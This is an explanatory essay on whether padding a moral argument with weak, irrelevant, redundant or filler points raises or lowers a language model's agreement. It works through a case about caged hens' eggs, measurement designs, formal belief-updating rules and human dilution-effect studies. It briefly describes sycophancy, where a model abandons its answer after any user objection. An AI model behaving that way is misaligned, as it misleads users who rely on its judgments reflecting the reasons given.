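# Padding moral arguments with weak or irrelevant points: does it raise or lower agreement in language models?

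## What it means to pad a moral argument

Padding is material added to an argument that gives little or no further reason to accept the conclusion. Readers may find the padded argument weaker than the plain one, or its length may impress them. Either could also happen with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People discuss moral questions with these models and use them to compare and grade arguments, so it matters whether a model agrees more with a long argument than with a short one that has the same substance.

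### A case to pad

The core argument for a moral claim is the strong reason or reasons for it before anyone adds to them. For example, someone might argue that it is wrong to buy eggs from caged hens because the hens suffer severely, the buyer saves very little, and it is wrong to support severe suffering for so small a saving.

Both factual parts have evidence behind them. In Our World in Data's *Do better cages or cage-free environments really improve the lives of hens?* (2023), Hannah Ritchie presents the research organisation Welfare Footprint's estimates of how long an average hen spends in pain in different kinds of housing. Cage-free hens spend 63% less time than caged hens in "disabling" pain, the second-worst of four grades, and 57% less in the grade below it. *Competitiveness of the UK egg sector, base year 2021* (van Horne and Bondt, 2023), which the British egg industry paid for,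 puts the cost of producing one egg at 5.01 pence in a conventional cage and 6.00 pence in a barn. Cages therefore save about 12 pence a dozen, measured at the farm rather than in the shop.

A core argument has to supply a real reason but doesn't have to be a proof, and this one can still be disputed. The pain estimates rest on uncertain inputs, and cage-free hens may break their breastbones more often than caged hens, though recent studies contest this. Someone could also accept every figure and still hold that the pain of hens counts for little.

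The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes an argument as an attempt to resolve disagreement by giving reasons for a point of view. It distinguishes an argument's merit, meaning how well the reasons justify the conclusion, from its power to persuade an audience. Padding barely changes an argument's merit, but whether it changes the power to persuade is an open question.

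### Four kinds of padding

Here are four sentences that a writer might add to the case about hens.

| Kind of padding | Added sentence | What it gives the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Weak point | Many American restaurant chains have promised to buy only cage-free eggs. | A slight reason to accept the claim |
| Irrelevant point | Most laying hens in the United States are white. | No reason, though the sentence is about hens |
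| Redundant point | Hens that live in cages go through a great deal of pain. | A reason that the reader already has |
| Filler | This is a serious question, and it deserves careful thought before anyone settles on an answer. | Length, and no reason at all |

The weak point supports the claim a little, because if many companies give up a product, that is some sign that people object to how farmers make it. But companies follow their customers and their competitors, and van Horne and Bondt note that some supermarket chains have since postponed their promises. The colour of the hens has no bearing on whether buying their eggs is wrong. An irrelevant point like this is easy to overlook because it is true and on topic.

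Three standard tests help to keep these apart. The philosophers Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair proposed that good reasons must be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, links each test to a mistake: the problematic premise, the irrelevant reason and the hasty conclusion. After thirty years of criticism, Blair kept all three tests in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, but in much-modified roles. The restaurants are relevant but would not be sufficient to support the conclusion alone. The white feathers are irrelevant, and filler contains no premise to test.

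Whether a point is redundant, by contrast, depends on what came before it. "Hens that live in cages go through a great deal of pain" would be a strong reason in an argument that had not yet mentioned suffering. Sometimes the repetition is obvious. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) gives the example of a debate in which "art can be evaluated objectively" followed "art can be assessed objectively". Other cases are harder to judge. *PLS: Welfare of laying hens*, a plain-language summary from the European Food Safety Authority, lists eleven welfare problems, including bone lesions, restricted movement and trouble resting. If a writer adds "and they cannot rest properly" to the core argument, a reader could take it as a new reason or as another instance of the suffering already mentioned. Researchers therefore have to specify the core argument before they decide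 what counts as padding.

Researchers also have to make sure that the added sentence contains no hidden reason. A remark about broken bones in cage-free barns would be a counter-argument, so a drop in agreement would be unsurprising. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models*, show one way to guard against this. Their instructions for rewriting moral dilemmas require changing exactly one morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather or the time of day, and forbid any change to relationships, intentions or outcomes. Filler needs the same care, including the kind Huang and Zhang (2026) used in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, which says that the speaker has thought about the question but gives no argument. Such filler still suggests that the speaker was diligent, and a reader might respond to that suggestion rather than to the length.

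### Two opposite expectations

Each weak or irrelevant point added to a moral argument might raise agreement with it. A reader who does not weigh every reason separately may take the argument's length as a sign that it is well supported. A language model could have learned the same shortcut if well-supported arguments in its training text tend to be long.

One might instead expect padding to lower agreement. If a reader forms a single impression of the whole case, weak points will woren that impression, and mentioning a restaurant chain's pledge will make the hens' suffering seem less serious than it did alone. Psychologists call this pattern in people the dilution effect. A reader may also suspect that the writer brought up restaurants only because the good reasons had run out.

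A careful reader who took each sentence at face value would agree very slightly more after the weak point, and the other three kinds of padding would not change their agreement. Formal rules for combining reasons make such predictions exact, but even the rough versions show why an experiment should test the four kinds separately. If a model agrees more with longer arguments regardless of content, all four should raise its agreement. If it credits each reason without checking whether it is new, the weak point and the redundant point should raise agreement, while filler should have no effect. One kind could also raise a model's agreement while another lowers it, and an average over all padding could then show no effect because the two cancel out.

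### Measuring a model's agreement

The simplest measure is a forced verdict, in which the model must say, for example, whether buying eggs from caged hens is wrong or acceptable. Huang and Zhang collected verdicts through yes/no questions, choices between two lettered options, and free replies that ended in a fixed line naming the verdict.

When answering yes/no questions, a model may favour "yes" or "no" regardless of what is asked. Huang and Zhang measure this bias by asking about the same act in two ways, "was it wrong?" and "was it acceptable?". A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of them, so the bias is the probability of "yes" to the first, plus the probability of "yes" to the second, minus one. If a model calls the egg purchase wrong 70% of the time when asked the first question, and acceptable 40% of the time when asked the second, the bias is 0.7 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.1, a lean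 towards "yes". Support for "wrong" is 70% by the first wording and 60% by the second, which average to 65%. Averaging removes the bias only if it is the same in both wordings and neither probability is near 0% or 100%.

A model can become much less sure that the purchase is wrong and still answer "wrong", so a verdict alone can miss the change. Ratings capture some of these changes. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) prompts models for a yes or no and a confidence level between 0.0 and 1.0. The wording of a rating question still matters, because confidence that an act is wrong is different from a judgment of how wrong it is.

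Researchers can also estimate how likely a model is to give a particular answer. They can read the probability of each possible next word directly from some models. For others, they ask the same question many times and count the answers. Huang and Zhang drew 21 answers to each moral question and measured how close the model was to being undecided as u = 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the share of answers that gave one of the two verdicts. An even split gives u = 1 and unanimity gives u = 0. Even when all 21 answers agree, the other verdict could have a true probability of up to about 13%.

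If a model already answers "wrong" in every sample after reading the core argument about hens, adding points cannot raise its agreement, so the experiment can only find that padding lowers agreement or has no effect. A fair test needs claims on which the model's agreement can rise or fall.

The flip rate is the share of cases in which a model abandons its first verdict. It is easy to compute and compare between models, but it does not measure how an argument affects a model that already agreed with its conclusion. If a model called caged eggs wrong at the start, an argument against them cannot flip its verdict, even if the padding strengthens or weakens that view.

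All of these measures need a matched control, which is the same prompt with only the tested text removed or replaced. Models often change their answer when they are simply asked again, so an argument may not have caused the flip that follows it. For their control, Huang and Zhang remove the user's challenge and keep the rest of the conversation identical, byte for byte. They then subtract the flip rate in the control from the flip rate with the challenge.

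To measure the effect of padding, an experimenter has to test the core argument both with and without it. In an invented example, a model calls the egg purchase wrong in 50% of draws with no argument, in 70% after the core argument, and in 65% after the core argument plus the restaurants. The agreement shift is the change in support from the no-argument control, so it is 20 points for the core argument and 15 for the padded version. An experimenter who tested only the padded version would report that the argument worked and miss that adding the restaurants lowered the shift by 5 points. Testing a third version, which replaces the restaurants with filler of the same length, would help to show whether the weak reason or the extra words caused the drop.

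The most direct experiment would continue from there, adding one point at a time and recording agreement at each dose, meaning the number of added points or the amount of filler. No published study appears to have done this with a moral argument. Existing experiments each match this design in some respects, and one of the main differences between them is the model's role.

### Reader, defender or judge

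In some studies, the model reads an argument and then states its own view of the claim. This setup is the closest to someone pasting the case about hens into a chatbot and asking what it thinks. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses it, with three to seven one-sided arguments for each of its historical, political and religious questions.

In other tests, the model has already answered, and the user pushes back. A model that has just called caged eggs acceptable, for example, must now keep or change that verdict. Its input includes both its earlier answer and the user's disagreement. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's views, and a sycophantic model might change its answer after any objection, padded or not. Longer padding could then look persuasive even though the model would have changed its answer without it.

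The third role is the judge model, which scores other people's arguments or chooses between them. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decide legal questions after reading submissions from opposing advocates. A judge model can prefer one side's argument without agreeing with its claim. It may find the padded case against caged eggs better organised or more thorough and still think the purchase acceptable. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reproduces a list of fifteen dimensions of argument quality, which treats persuading the audience, using clear language and rebutting foreseeable objections as separate dimensions. Padding could raise some of those scores while agreement with the claim fell.

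The same text can be presented to a model as part of different tasks. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) used pairs of conflicting answers and presented the opposing answer either as a user's rebuttal in a second turn or side by side with the model's original answer in a single prompt that asked for the more accurate one. Without such a comparison, a difference in results between two studies of padding may only reflect the different tasks they gave the model.

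### Scoring without an agreed answer

Kim and Khashabi used multiple-choice questions, in part because each has a definite correct answer. This let them count how often a model gave up a correct answer, which is a failure, separately from how often it gave up a wrong one, which is an improvement. A single flip rate would combine the two.

Moral claims can seldom be checked against a known answer. The European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens in 2012 but continued to allow larger "enriched" ones, which still made up 35.7% of its laying-hen capacity in 2025 (European Commission, 2026). The European Food Safety Authority recommends cage-free housing on welfare grounds, but that does not settle whether it is wrong for a shopper to buy cheaper eggs from caged hens, and people who know all the facts disagree. So if a model changes its answer from "acceptable" to "wrong" after reading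 the core argument, nobody can mark the change as an error. The model may have responded to a good reason, as it should.

Majority opinion is not a reliable guide to the right answer to a moral question. Huang and Zhang took their moral questions from ETHICS, a collection of short cases with consensus labels, but did not treat those labels as the truth. On the moral cases, they measured only changes in the models' answers. They added a separate set of arithmetic problems to distinguish correcting a mistake from giving up a right answer.

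Padding partly avoids the difficulty, because the comparison is between two versions of the same case. Whatever the right view of caged eggs is, the colour of the hens should not affect it, so a model that changes its answer because the argument mentions white feathers has made a mistake, whether it agrees more or less. The same reasoning applies to redundant points and most filler. It applies less clearly to weak points, which should count for a little, though nobody can say exactly how much.

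A fall in agreement can be defensible too. If a speaker who could have made any argument brings up restaurant chains, a listener may reasonably suspect that the speaker had no better reasons. In an experiment, this suspicion is mistaken because the researcher added the restaurants on purpose, but the model usually has no way to detect that.

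## How reasons might be combined, and what each rule predicts for padding

The effect of padding depends on how a reader combines several reasons into one judgment. The four main rules are Bayesian updating, weighted averaging, inference about the speaker, and treating length as a sign of strength. They can predict the same response to the core argument but different responses once padding is added. The examples below apply each rule to the case against eggs from caged hens, using invented numbers and counting the core argument as a single strong reason.

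### Bayesian updating

Bayes' theorem gives the change in belief that probability theory requires when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1 and has no bearing on it if the ratio is 1.

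Suppose a reader starts undecided, with odds of 1, and the core argument has a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become 4, which is a probability of 0.80. If the restaurant chains' promises are independent evidence with a ratio of 1.2, the odds rise to 4.8 and the probability to about 0.83. Adding the white feathers or filler to the core argument leaves the probability at 0.80, because each has a ratio of 1. The ratio depends on what the reader already knows, so the repeated sentence about pain also has a ratio of 1 for someone who has just read that the hens suffer. A reader who overlooked this and multiplied by 4 again would reach 0.94.

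Under this rule, padding of these four kinds never lowers agreement, and each independent weak point raises it. Five such points, each with a ratio of 1.2, would take the reader from 0.80 to 0.91. But if supermarkets and restaurants made their promises under the same public pressure, the promises are not independent, and the second should count for less than the first.

One weak point raises the probability so little that an experiment could miss it. If a model's share of "wrong" verdicts matched these probabilities, an experimenter would need to sample about 1,600 verdicts on each version for the difference to reach twice its standard error. A smaller experiment that finds no effect therefore does not rule out Bayesian updating.

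Likelihood ratios for moral claims are an idealisation. Nobody can count the cases in which buying caged eggs is wrong and compare them with cases in which it is acceptable, the way an engineer can count how often broken machines produce oversized parts. The hens' pain is also the same whichever moral view is right. A ratio of 4 can only represent how strongly a reader thinks the reason favours the claim.

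Some evidence suggests that language models come close to this rule on factual questions. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six models three rounds of evidence from historical criminal trials in London. Without instructions on how to update, the larger models' probabilities of guilt correlated moderately with Bayesian predictions, and the smaller models followed those predictions less closely. But the trials contained no deliberate padding, and unlike the question of whether a man stole a banknote, the hen question may not have a true answer.

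Cheng and colleagues also test departures from Bayes' theorem, including a formula from the economist David Grether. For two competing hypotheses, it amounts to:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

With α and β both at 1, the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating. Setting β to 0.5 makes the reader underrate every reason, so the core argument brings them only to 0.67, but the point about restaurants still raises that to 0.69. Setting α to 0.5 instead makes the reader discount their earlier belief whenever a new reason arrives, so they reach 0.80 after the core argument and fall to 0.71 after the point about restaurants. Of these settings, only discounting the earlier belief produces a dilution effect.

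### Weighted averaging

The psychologist Norman Anderson argued that people often combine information by averaging it. In his account, each piece of information has a value, which is its position on the scale of judgment, and a weight, which is its importance. Anderson (2016), in *Information Integration Theory*, stresses that these are separate properties. The rule is:

judgment = sum of (weight × value) ÷ sum of weights

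Both sums include an initial impression, the reader's view before receiving any information. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means that buying the eggs is certainly wrong, a reader might start at a neutral 5 with a weight of 1. If the core argument has a value of 9 and a weight of 2, the judgment is (5 × 1 + 9 × 2) ÷ 3 = 7.67.

Adding the restaurants, with a value of 6 and a weight of 1, lowers the judgment to 29 ÷ 4 = 7.25, even though 6 is on the "wrong" side of neutral. Any point with a value below the current judgment lowers the average. On its own, the same sentence would have raised the judgment from 5 to 5.5. Adding the white feathers instead, with a value of 5 and a weight of 1, lowers the judgment to 7.0. Repeating the strong reason instead, with its full weight, raises the judgment to 41 ÷ 5 = 8.2, because the neutral starting point then makes up a smaller share of the total weight.

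That rise also appears when people rate one another. Kaplan (1970), in *Forming impressions of personality*, asked 36 students how much they would like people described by one to six traits. Among students with a positive initial outlook, ratings of people with favourable traits rose from 58.6 out of 70 for one trait to 66.7 for six, although the added traits were about as favourable as the first. Averaging also predicts that the initial impression should matter less as traits accumulate, so students with positive and negative outlooks should converge, but they didn't. Kaplan suggested that the longer lists might have contained less new information than their length implied, because one favourable trait tends to suggest another.

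Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, proposed that people form a judgment and then move it part of the way towards each new item. This process can produce averaging without any mental arithmetic. People compare each new item with their current judgment rather than with the earlier evidence, so they may not notice when an item is redundant.

Lopes tested this against Bayesian updating by asking students to diagnose a milling machine from two samples of ten parts. In one experiment, 75% of the machine's parts were either oversized or undersized, depending on the fault. A sample with six large parts and four small ones multiplies the odds of the first fault by 9. When the stronger of two samples came second, students moved in the Bayesian direction 92% of the time. When a weaker sample supporting the same fault came second, they did so only 25% of the time. A second experiment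 gave a similar pattern. This is hard to explain as a reaction to padding, because the second sample was useful evidence.

The main difficulty with using averaging to predict the effect of padding is that the rule doesn't fix the weights. A reader who gives the white feathers no weight stays at 7.67, so finding no change after an irrelevant point would not refute the rule. The weights can also depend on the values. In Birnbaum's *Morality Judgments* (1972), students rated how wrong it would be to do both of two bad things, such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbour's dog. An averaging model's predictions correlated with the ratings at about 0.94 and 0.95 in two experiments, but the ratings were closer to the value of the worse act than fixed weights allow. If grave considerations also get extra weight in arguments, padding would dilute the effect of severe suffering less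 than the example suggests.

Padding could also lower agreement without averaging. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* describes an experiment with simple visual stimuli in which people judged the combined evidence accurately. The paper attributes the apparent dilution to people overestimating the strong evidence when it stood alone, because they made inferences about the features they had not seen. For the hens, this would mean that the plain argument looked too strong, perhaps because readers assumed that there were further reasons, and that the padding removed this assumption.

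### Inference about the speaker

Bayesian updating and averaging, as described so far, take each point at face value. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) note in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* that formal models of belief typically do this, although even young children can discount information from an untrustworthy source. They model a listener who also considers why the speaker chose that evidence.

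The model has three steps. It begins with a literal listener, who takes evidence at face value. A speaker with a goal then tends to choose whatever would move that literal listener furthest towards the goal. In the simplest case, where all the available evidence is true and equally informative, the speaker's choice follows this formula:

probability of choosing a piece of evidence ∝ (literal listener's belief in the speaker's claim after seeing it)^β

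The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how strongly the speaker wants to persuade. The speaker picks at random when β = 0 and always picks the strongest item when β is very high. A pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' theorem to the speaker's choice. A listener who expects the strongest item but receives a weak one has evidence that nothing stronger was available.

In the hen example, suppose a speaker would mention restaurants only if they had no better second reason. The reader thinks the chance of this is 30% if buying the eggs is wrong and 60% if it is acceptable. The core argument left the odds that buying is wrong at 4. The restaurant point itself raises them by a factor of 1.2, but the sign that the speaker had nothing better halves them, so they fall to 4 × 1.2 × (0.3 ÷ 0.6) = 2.4, and the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.71. If the 30% were 50%, the two effects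 would cancel exactly.

The reader still applies Bayes' theorem, but to two pieces of evidence. The restaurants made promises, which slightly supports the claim, and the speaker resorted to mentioning them, which counts against it. Lowering agreement can be correct if the reader learns something from the speaker's choice, but it is an error if the reader learns only that the promises exist.

This argument needs a further assumption, because a speaker who stops after the core argument hasn't offered a better second reason either. The padded version does worse only if the reader treats silence as weaker evidence that the speaker has no better reason, for instance because the speaker may have thought one good reason was enough.

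Predictions are less definite for the other kinds of padding. A speaker who offers white feathers as a reason looks more desperate than one who offers restaurants, but a reader may take the feathers as background and infer nothing. Repeating a reason could suggest that the speaker has no others, or only that this one matters most. A long defence may also suggest that the speaker expected resistance, since people seldom justify at length what they think others already accept.

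To test their account, Barnett and colleagues devised a game called the Stick Contest. A judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each may reveal one. The judge knows that one contestant earns money for a verdict of "longer" and the other for "shorter".

A 6-inch stick from the first contestant is weak evidence for "longer". The expected average of all five sticks is 5.2 inches if the contestant picked this one at random, but only about 4 inches if it is the longest of the five. So what the judge should conclude depends on how they think the contestant chose the stick.

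The experiment recruited 804 people online, of whom 723 passed the attention and understanding checks. Participants first saw an example set of sticks, measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, and said which one each contestant would show first. Then they acted as the judge and used a slider to report their belief after the first contestant showed a stick. The researchers set the stick's length so that some participants saw weak evidence and others saw strong evidence. Weak evidence backfired among the 67% who had expected the strongest stick, leaving their belief in the contestant's side at 34.7 on a 100-point scale, where 50 meant undecided. The others ended at 50.1, so they showed no weak evidence effect. An earlier sample of 708 people gave similar results, with those who expected the strongest stick averaging 37.5.

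The difference between the groups is better evidence for the account than the formal comparison of models. The best-fitting version, which used each person's expectations, scored −16.4 on a measure of fit where lower is better. A rival scored −13.3, and each score had an uncertainty of about 9. The rival includes no speaker and assumes that evidence lowers belief whenever it falls short of some minimum acceptable strength. But Barnett and colleagues measured expectations rather than manipulating them, so another difference between the two groups could explain the result.

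The Stick Contest differs from a padded moral argument in two ways. It tests a weak item alone, whereas the point about restaurants comes after a strong reason. Stick lengths also have a known maximum, so a judge can tell exactly how far a 6-inch stick falls short, but a reader has no such scale for reasons against caged eggs.

Some evidence suggests that weak points can backfire without any inference about a speaker. The abstract of *When good evidence goes bad* (Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman, 2011), quoted in *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, reports an experiment that ruled out the explanation that weak evidence implies the absence of stronger evidence. In work described by New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), researchers suggest instead that mentioning one weak cause leads people to neglect the others. Mentioning the restaurants might then distract readers from the hens' suffering,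 although this seems less likely when they have just read about it. Neglect of other causes is compatible with inference about the speaker, and the Stick Contest does not show that such inference is the only cause.

### Number and length as cues

Dual-process theories of persuasion distinguish between evaluating arguments carefully and relying on shortcuts. The best-known versions are Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model and Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, both from the 1980s. According to these theories, people who lack the motivation or ability to examine an argument may respond to simple cues instead, such as the speaker's expertise or how many arguments there seem to be.

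A crude formula for the length cue is:

judgment = 5 + 0.5 × number of sentences

If the core argument about hens takes three sentences, the reader's agreement reaches 6.5. A fourth sentence raises it to 7.0, whether that sentence mentions restaurants or feathers, repeats the point about pain, or says that the question deserves careful thought. The formula can't hold for long arguments, since it would soon run past the end of the scale, but it predicts that every kind of padding raises agreement. If the reader counted apparent reasons instead of sentences, every kind except filler would raise agreement, because filler doesn't look like a reason.

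The theories also predict that the benefit of length should shrink or disappear when people read carefully, because they should notice that the restaurants add little. It is less clear what corresponds to careful reading in a language model, which processes the whole prompt whether or not the task is important. One way to look for a similar pattern would be to compare a model's immediate answers with the answers it gives after writing out its reasoning about each point, but this reasoning might not weaken the effect of length.

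### Comparisons that separate the rules

The table gives the direction in which each rule moves agreement when someone adds padding to a strong core argument.

| Rule | Weak point | Irrelevant point | Redundant point | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | Small rise | No change | No change | No change |
| Weighted averaging | Fall | Fall, or no change if it has no weight | Rise, or no change if it has no weight | Fall, or no change if it has no weight |
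| Inference about the speaker | Fall if the reader expected something better | Fall if it seems meant as a reason | No change or fall | No change or fall |
| Number or length as a cue | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise if length is the cue |

If agreement rises after the restaurants are mentioned, a comparison with filler of the same length can help show whether the rise comes from the slight reason or the added length. The white feathers can help test whether a model counts apparent reasons, because they look more like a reason than filler does but give no support.

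Both averaging and inference about the speaker could explain a fall in agreement after the restaurants are added. Repeating the strong reason would help tell them apart, because averaging predicts a rise if the repetition has any weight, while inference about the speaker predicts no rise. Presenting the restaurants without the core argument would also help. Averaging from a neutral start then predicts a small rise, from 5 to 5.5 in the example, but a reader who expected the speaker's best reason could end up below neutral. In the Stick Contest, participants who expected the strongest stick and saw a weak one ended up below neutral on average.

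An experimenter can also change how the extra sentence appears to have been chosen. One version of the prompt could present it as an advocate's second-best reason, and another could explain that a computer drew it at random from a list of true statements about eggs. If agreement falls because the model draws inferences about the speaker, the fall should disappear in the random version, leaving the small Bayesian rise. Averaging predicts the same fall in both versions, provided the explanation does not change the weight of the sentence. An equal fall in both would favour averaging, but the model may have failed to use the explanation, so the prompt should also include a question about how the sentence was chosen.

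Adding several weak points distinguishes Bayesian updating from averaging more clearly than adding one. With five independent points as weak as the restaurants, the Bayesian reader's agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.91, while the averaging reader's falls from 7.67 to 6.63. More such points would move the Bayesian reader towards certainty, but the averaging reader would never fall below 6, the value of each weak point.

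## Experiments with people: when extra points weaken a case

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley named the dilution effect in 1981. They asked people to read a short description of someone and predict how that person would behave. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, describe one task, predicting a student's grade point average. From study time alone, people predicted high marks for a student who studied 31 hours a week and low marks for one who studied 3. When the description also mentioned irrelevant details, such as how many plants the student kept, the predictions moved towards the average, sometimes dramatically.

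A detail counted as nondiagnostic if a separate group of people had judged it useless for the prediction. This is a looser test than requiring a likelihood ratio of 1, because students with good marks might keep slightly more plants and the group's judgments would not reveal it.

Nisbett and his colleagues explained the effect with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's idea that people predict a person's outcome by judging whom that person most resembles. A student who studies 3 hours a week resembles someone with low marks. Houseplants are not part of most people's picture of a failing student, so mentioning them makes the student a worse match. On this account, any detail that people don't associate with the outcome can weaken the match, even if it suggests nothing about marks.

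### The size of the effect

Tetlock and Boettger measured dilution by asking 160 undergraduates each to predict the GPA of Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and to estimate how likely it was that David, a psychotherapy patient, abused children. The strong evidence about David was either that he had violent sexual fantasies and a drinking problem, or that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school. Some participants also read irrelevant details, for example that Robert was cheerful and sometimes played tennis, or that David had injured his back skiing.

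To choose these details, the researchers had 45 students rate about a hundred candidates and kept only those that at least 80% agreed had no predictive value. Another 15 confirmed that the details were still uninformative in combination. Then 40 more confirmed that the details did not suggest an average person, since that impression would have justified predicting an average result.

Half of the participants expected to explain themselves in a taped interview afterwards. The researchers promised the other half confidentiality. The table shows how extreme the average prediction was, measured as its distance from the neutral point. That point was a GPA of 3.0 for Robert and 6 on an 11-point scale for David.

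| What participants read | Robert, no interview | Robert, interview | David, no interview | David, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Strong evidence and irrelevant details | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Strong evidence and more reasons for the same conclusion | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| Strong evidence and reasons for the opposite conclusion | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

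Among people who expected no interview, irrelevant details made predictions 45% less extreme for Robert and 38% less extreme for David. Among people who expected one, the reduction was 82% for both men. In this group, irrelevant details brought predictions about Robert almost as close to the average as opposing evidence did. Each number in the table comes from only 20 people, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern is the same for both men.

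The thoughts that participants wrote down suggest that those who expected to justify their answers in an interview worked harder to find a use for every detail. One took the fact that Robert had never dated anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his marks. Another thought his cheerfulness showed superficiality, and a third concluded from his sport that he had plenty of energy and would do well. Those who formed more complex impressions gave milder predictions, but this complexity explained only part of the interview's effect. The interview did not simply make people cautious, since their predictions from strong evidence alone were no milder.

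If models behave in the same way, the common remedy of telling them to consider every point carefully, or to justify their verdict, could backfire. It might lead them to treat an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the hens, as significant.

The table's third row is this experiment's closest test of adding weak points. For example, some participants learned that the hard-working Robert also enjoyed intellectual activities. Predictions became more extreme in all four columns, although the rise was too small to be statistically significant among people who expected no interview. Averaging can explain a rise only if the added reasons pointed to a more extreme result than participants were already predicting. They may well have done so, since the researchers selected reasons whose direction students agreed on and did not look for weak ones.

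None of this shows which prediction was wrong, because Robert is invented and has no true GPA. Finding out requires a task with answers that researchers can check. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* used a visual task of this kind, and people's mistake was to overrate the strong evidence when it stood alone.

### Whether readers expect every detail to matter

Tetlock and Boettger also consider that their participants may have been sensible. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that people seldom mention things irrelevant to a conversation. Someone who reads about Robert's tennis may therefore assume that the researcher included it for a reason and try to work out what it was.

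Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, tested this with descriptions of a product. Participants judged the product more favourably after positive information than after negative information, and irrelevant information narrowed the gap. But the gap did not narrow among the half of participants who were warned, before reading the description, that some of the information might not be relevant to their task. The researchers used this warning to cast doubt on the usual rules of conversation. The same warning would be easy to add to a prompt for a language model.

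Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, had already found a different result. In three experiments with a total of 259 people, telling participants to separate useful from useless information did not reduce dilution. Dilution disappeared only when participants removed the useless items before making their judgment. Kemmelmeier took this as evidence against the conversational explanation, since people who have just identified a detail as useless should no longer assume that it matters.

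The two findings may conflict because the experiments used different instructions. A warning that some information may be irrelevant changes what the reader expects of the speaker, while an instruction to sort the information may leave that expectation in place. This is a guess, and the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. If Kemmelmeier is right, asking a model to identify the weak and irrelevant points in a padded argument will not be enough, and someone will have to delete them before the model gives its verdict.

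Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, used a court case to try to keep participants from treating the information as coming from the experimenter. Participants read about a fatal assault in Paris and estimated how likely it was that the defendant, Siem, had attacked the victim. Everyone then learned that Siem had repeatedly threatened the victim in a dispute over drugs. Half also learned that Siem walked with long strides and liked brightly coloured clothes.

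Madsen and colleagues report that dilution occurred, but their numbers are less clear. In one version the statements had no named source. People who read only about the threats raised their estimate from 60.7 to 69.9 out of 100, and people who also read about the clothes raised theirs from 64.4 to 69.2. The two groups finished almost level, so the second group's smaller rise reflects its higher starting point. In the version with witnesses, estimates rose by about 7 points after the threats alone and fell by about 1 point when the irrelevant statement followed. But a reliable witness always described the threats and an unreliable one always described the clothes, so distrust of the second witness could have caused the difference.

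Their next study addressed this by swapping the witnesses' roles for half of its 100 participants. Participants now estimated how a jury would react. When the reliable witness described the threats, adding the unreliable witness's irrelevant statement lowered the estimate from 71.6 to 63.8. With the roles reversed, the estimate went from 56.1 to 58.6, which was not a significant change. Madsen and colleagues suggest that irrelevant information does less damage when it comes from a reliable source. But in the reversed version, hearing about the threats from the unreliable witness had already lowered belief in Siem's guilt from 64.2 to 56.1, so there was no rise for the irrelevant statement to dilute. Neither version covers a padded essay, in which the strong reason and the padding come from the same author.

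Other evidence suggests that dilution doesn't need a conversation. Kemmelmeier later pointed out that it also occurs in accounting audits, where the irrelevant information may come from no one in particular or from someone trying to deceive. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (2017) reports less dilution in auditors' judgments of fraud risk when they answered in frequencies, such as 5 in 100, than when they gave probabilities. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on the form of the answer. Researchers who test models with only one kind of rating could mistake an effect of the scale for a response to padding.

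Some details may also be too obviously irrelevant to do harm. Tetlock and Boettger predicted that dilution would disappear if the added facts were so remote that nobody could connect them with the question, such as methane storms on Jupiter. In a master's thesis on choosing job candidates, Seth found no effect of plainly irrelevant information on judgments, but information that only seemed relevant did change how people ranked the candidates. This fits the prediction, though one thesis is thin support. It also suggests that a true statement about hens may dilute a case against caged eggs more than a statement about Jupiter would.

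### Details that fit the picture

If irrelevant details weaken a prediction by making someone resemble a category less, then details that increase the resemblance should strengthen it. The averaging explanation does not imply this. Two experiments in Peters and Rothbart (2000), *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, support the resemblance explanation. Irrelevant information could weaken the link between category and behaviour, leave it unchanged or strengthen it, depending on how typical the details were of the category. Peters and Rothbart argue that the 1981 experiments found dilution because the details they used happened to fit the category poorly.

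In an invented example, a student studies 31 hours a week and owns many pens. The pens are no reason to expect good marks, but they fit the image of a diligent student, so people might predict a higher GPA than they would from the hours alone. If the student had a motorbike instead of the pens, people might predict a lower GPA.

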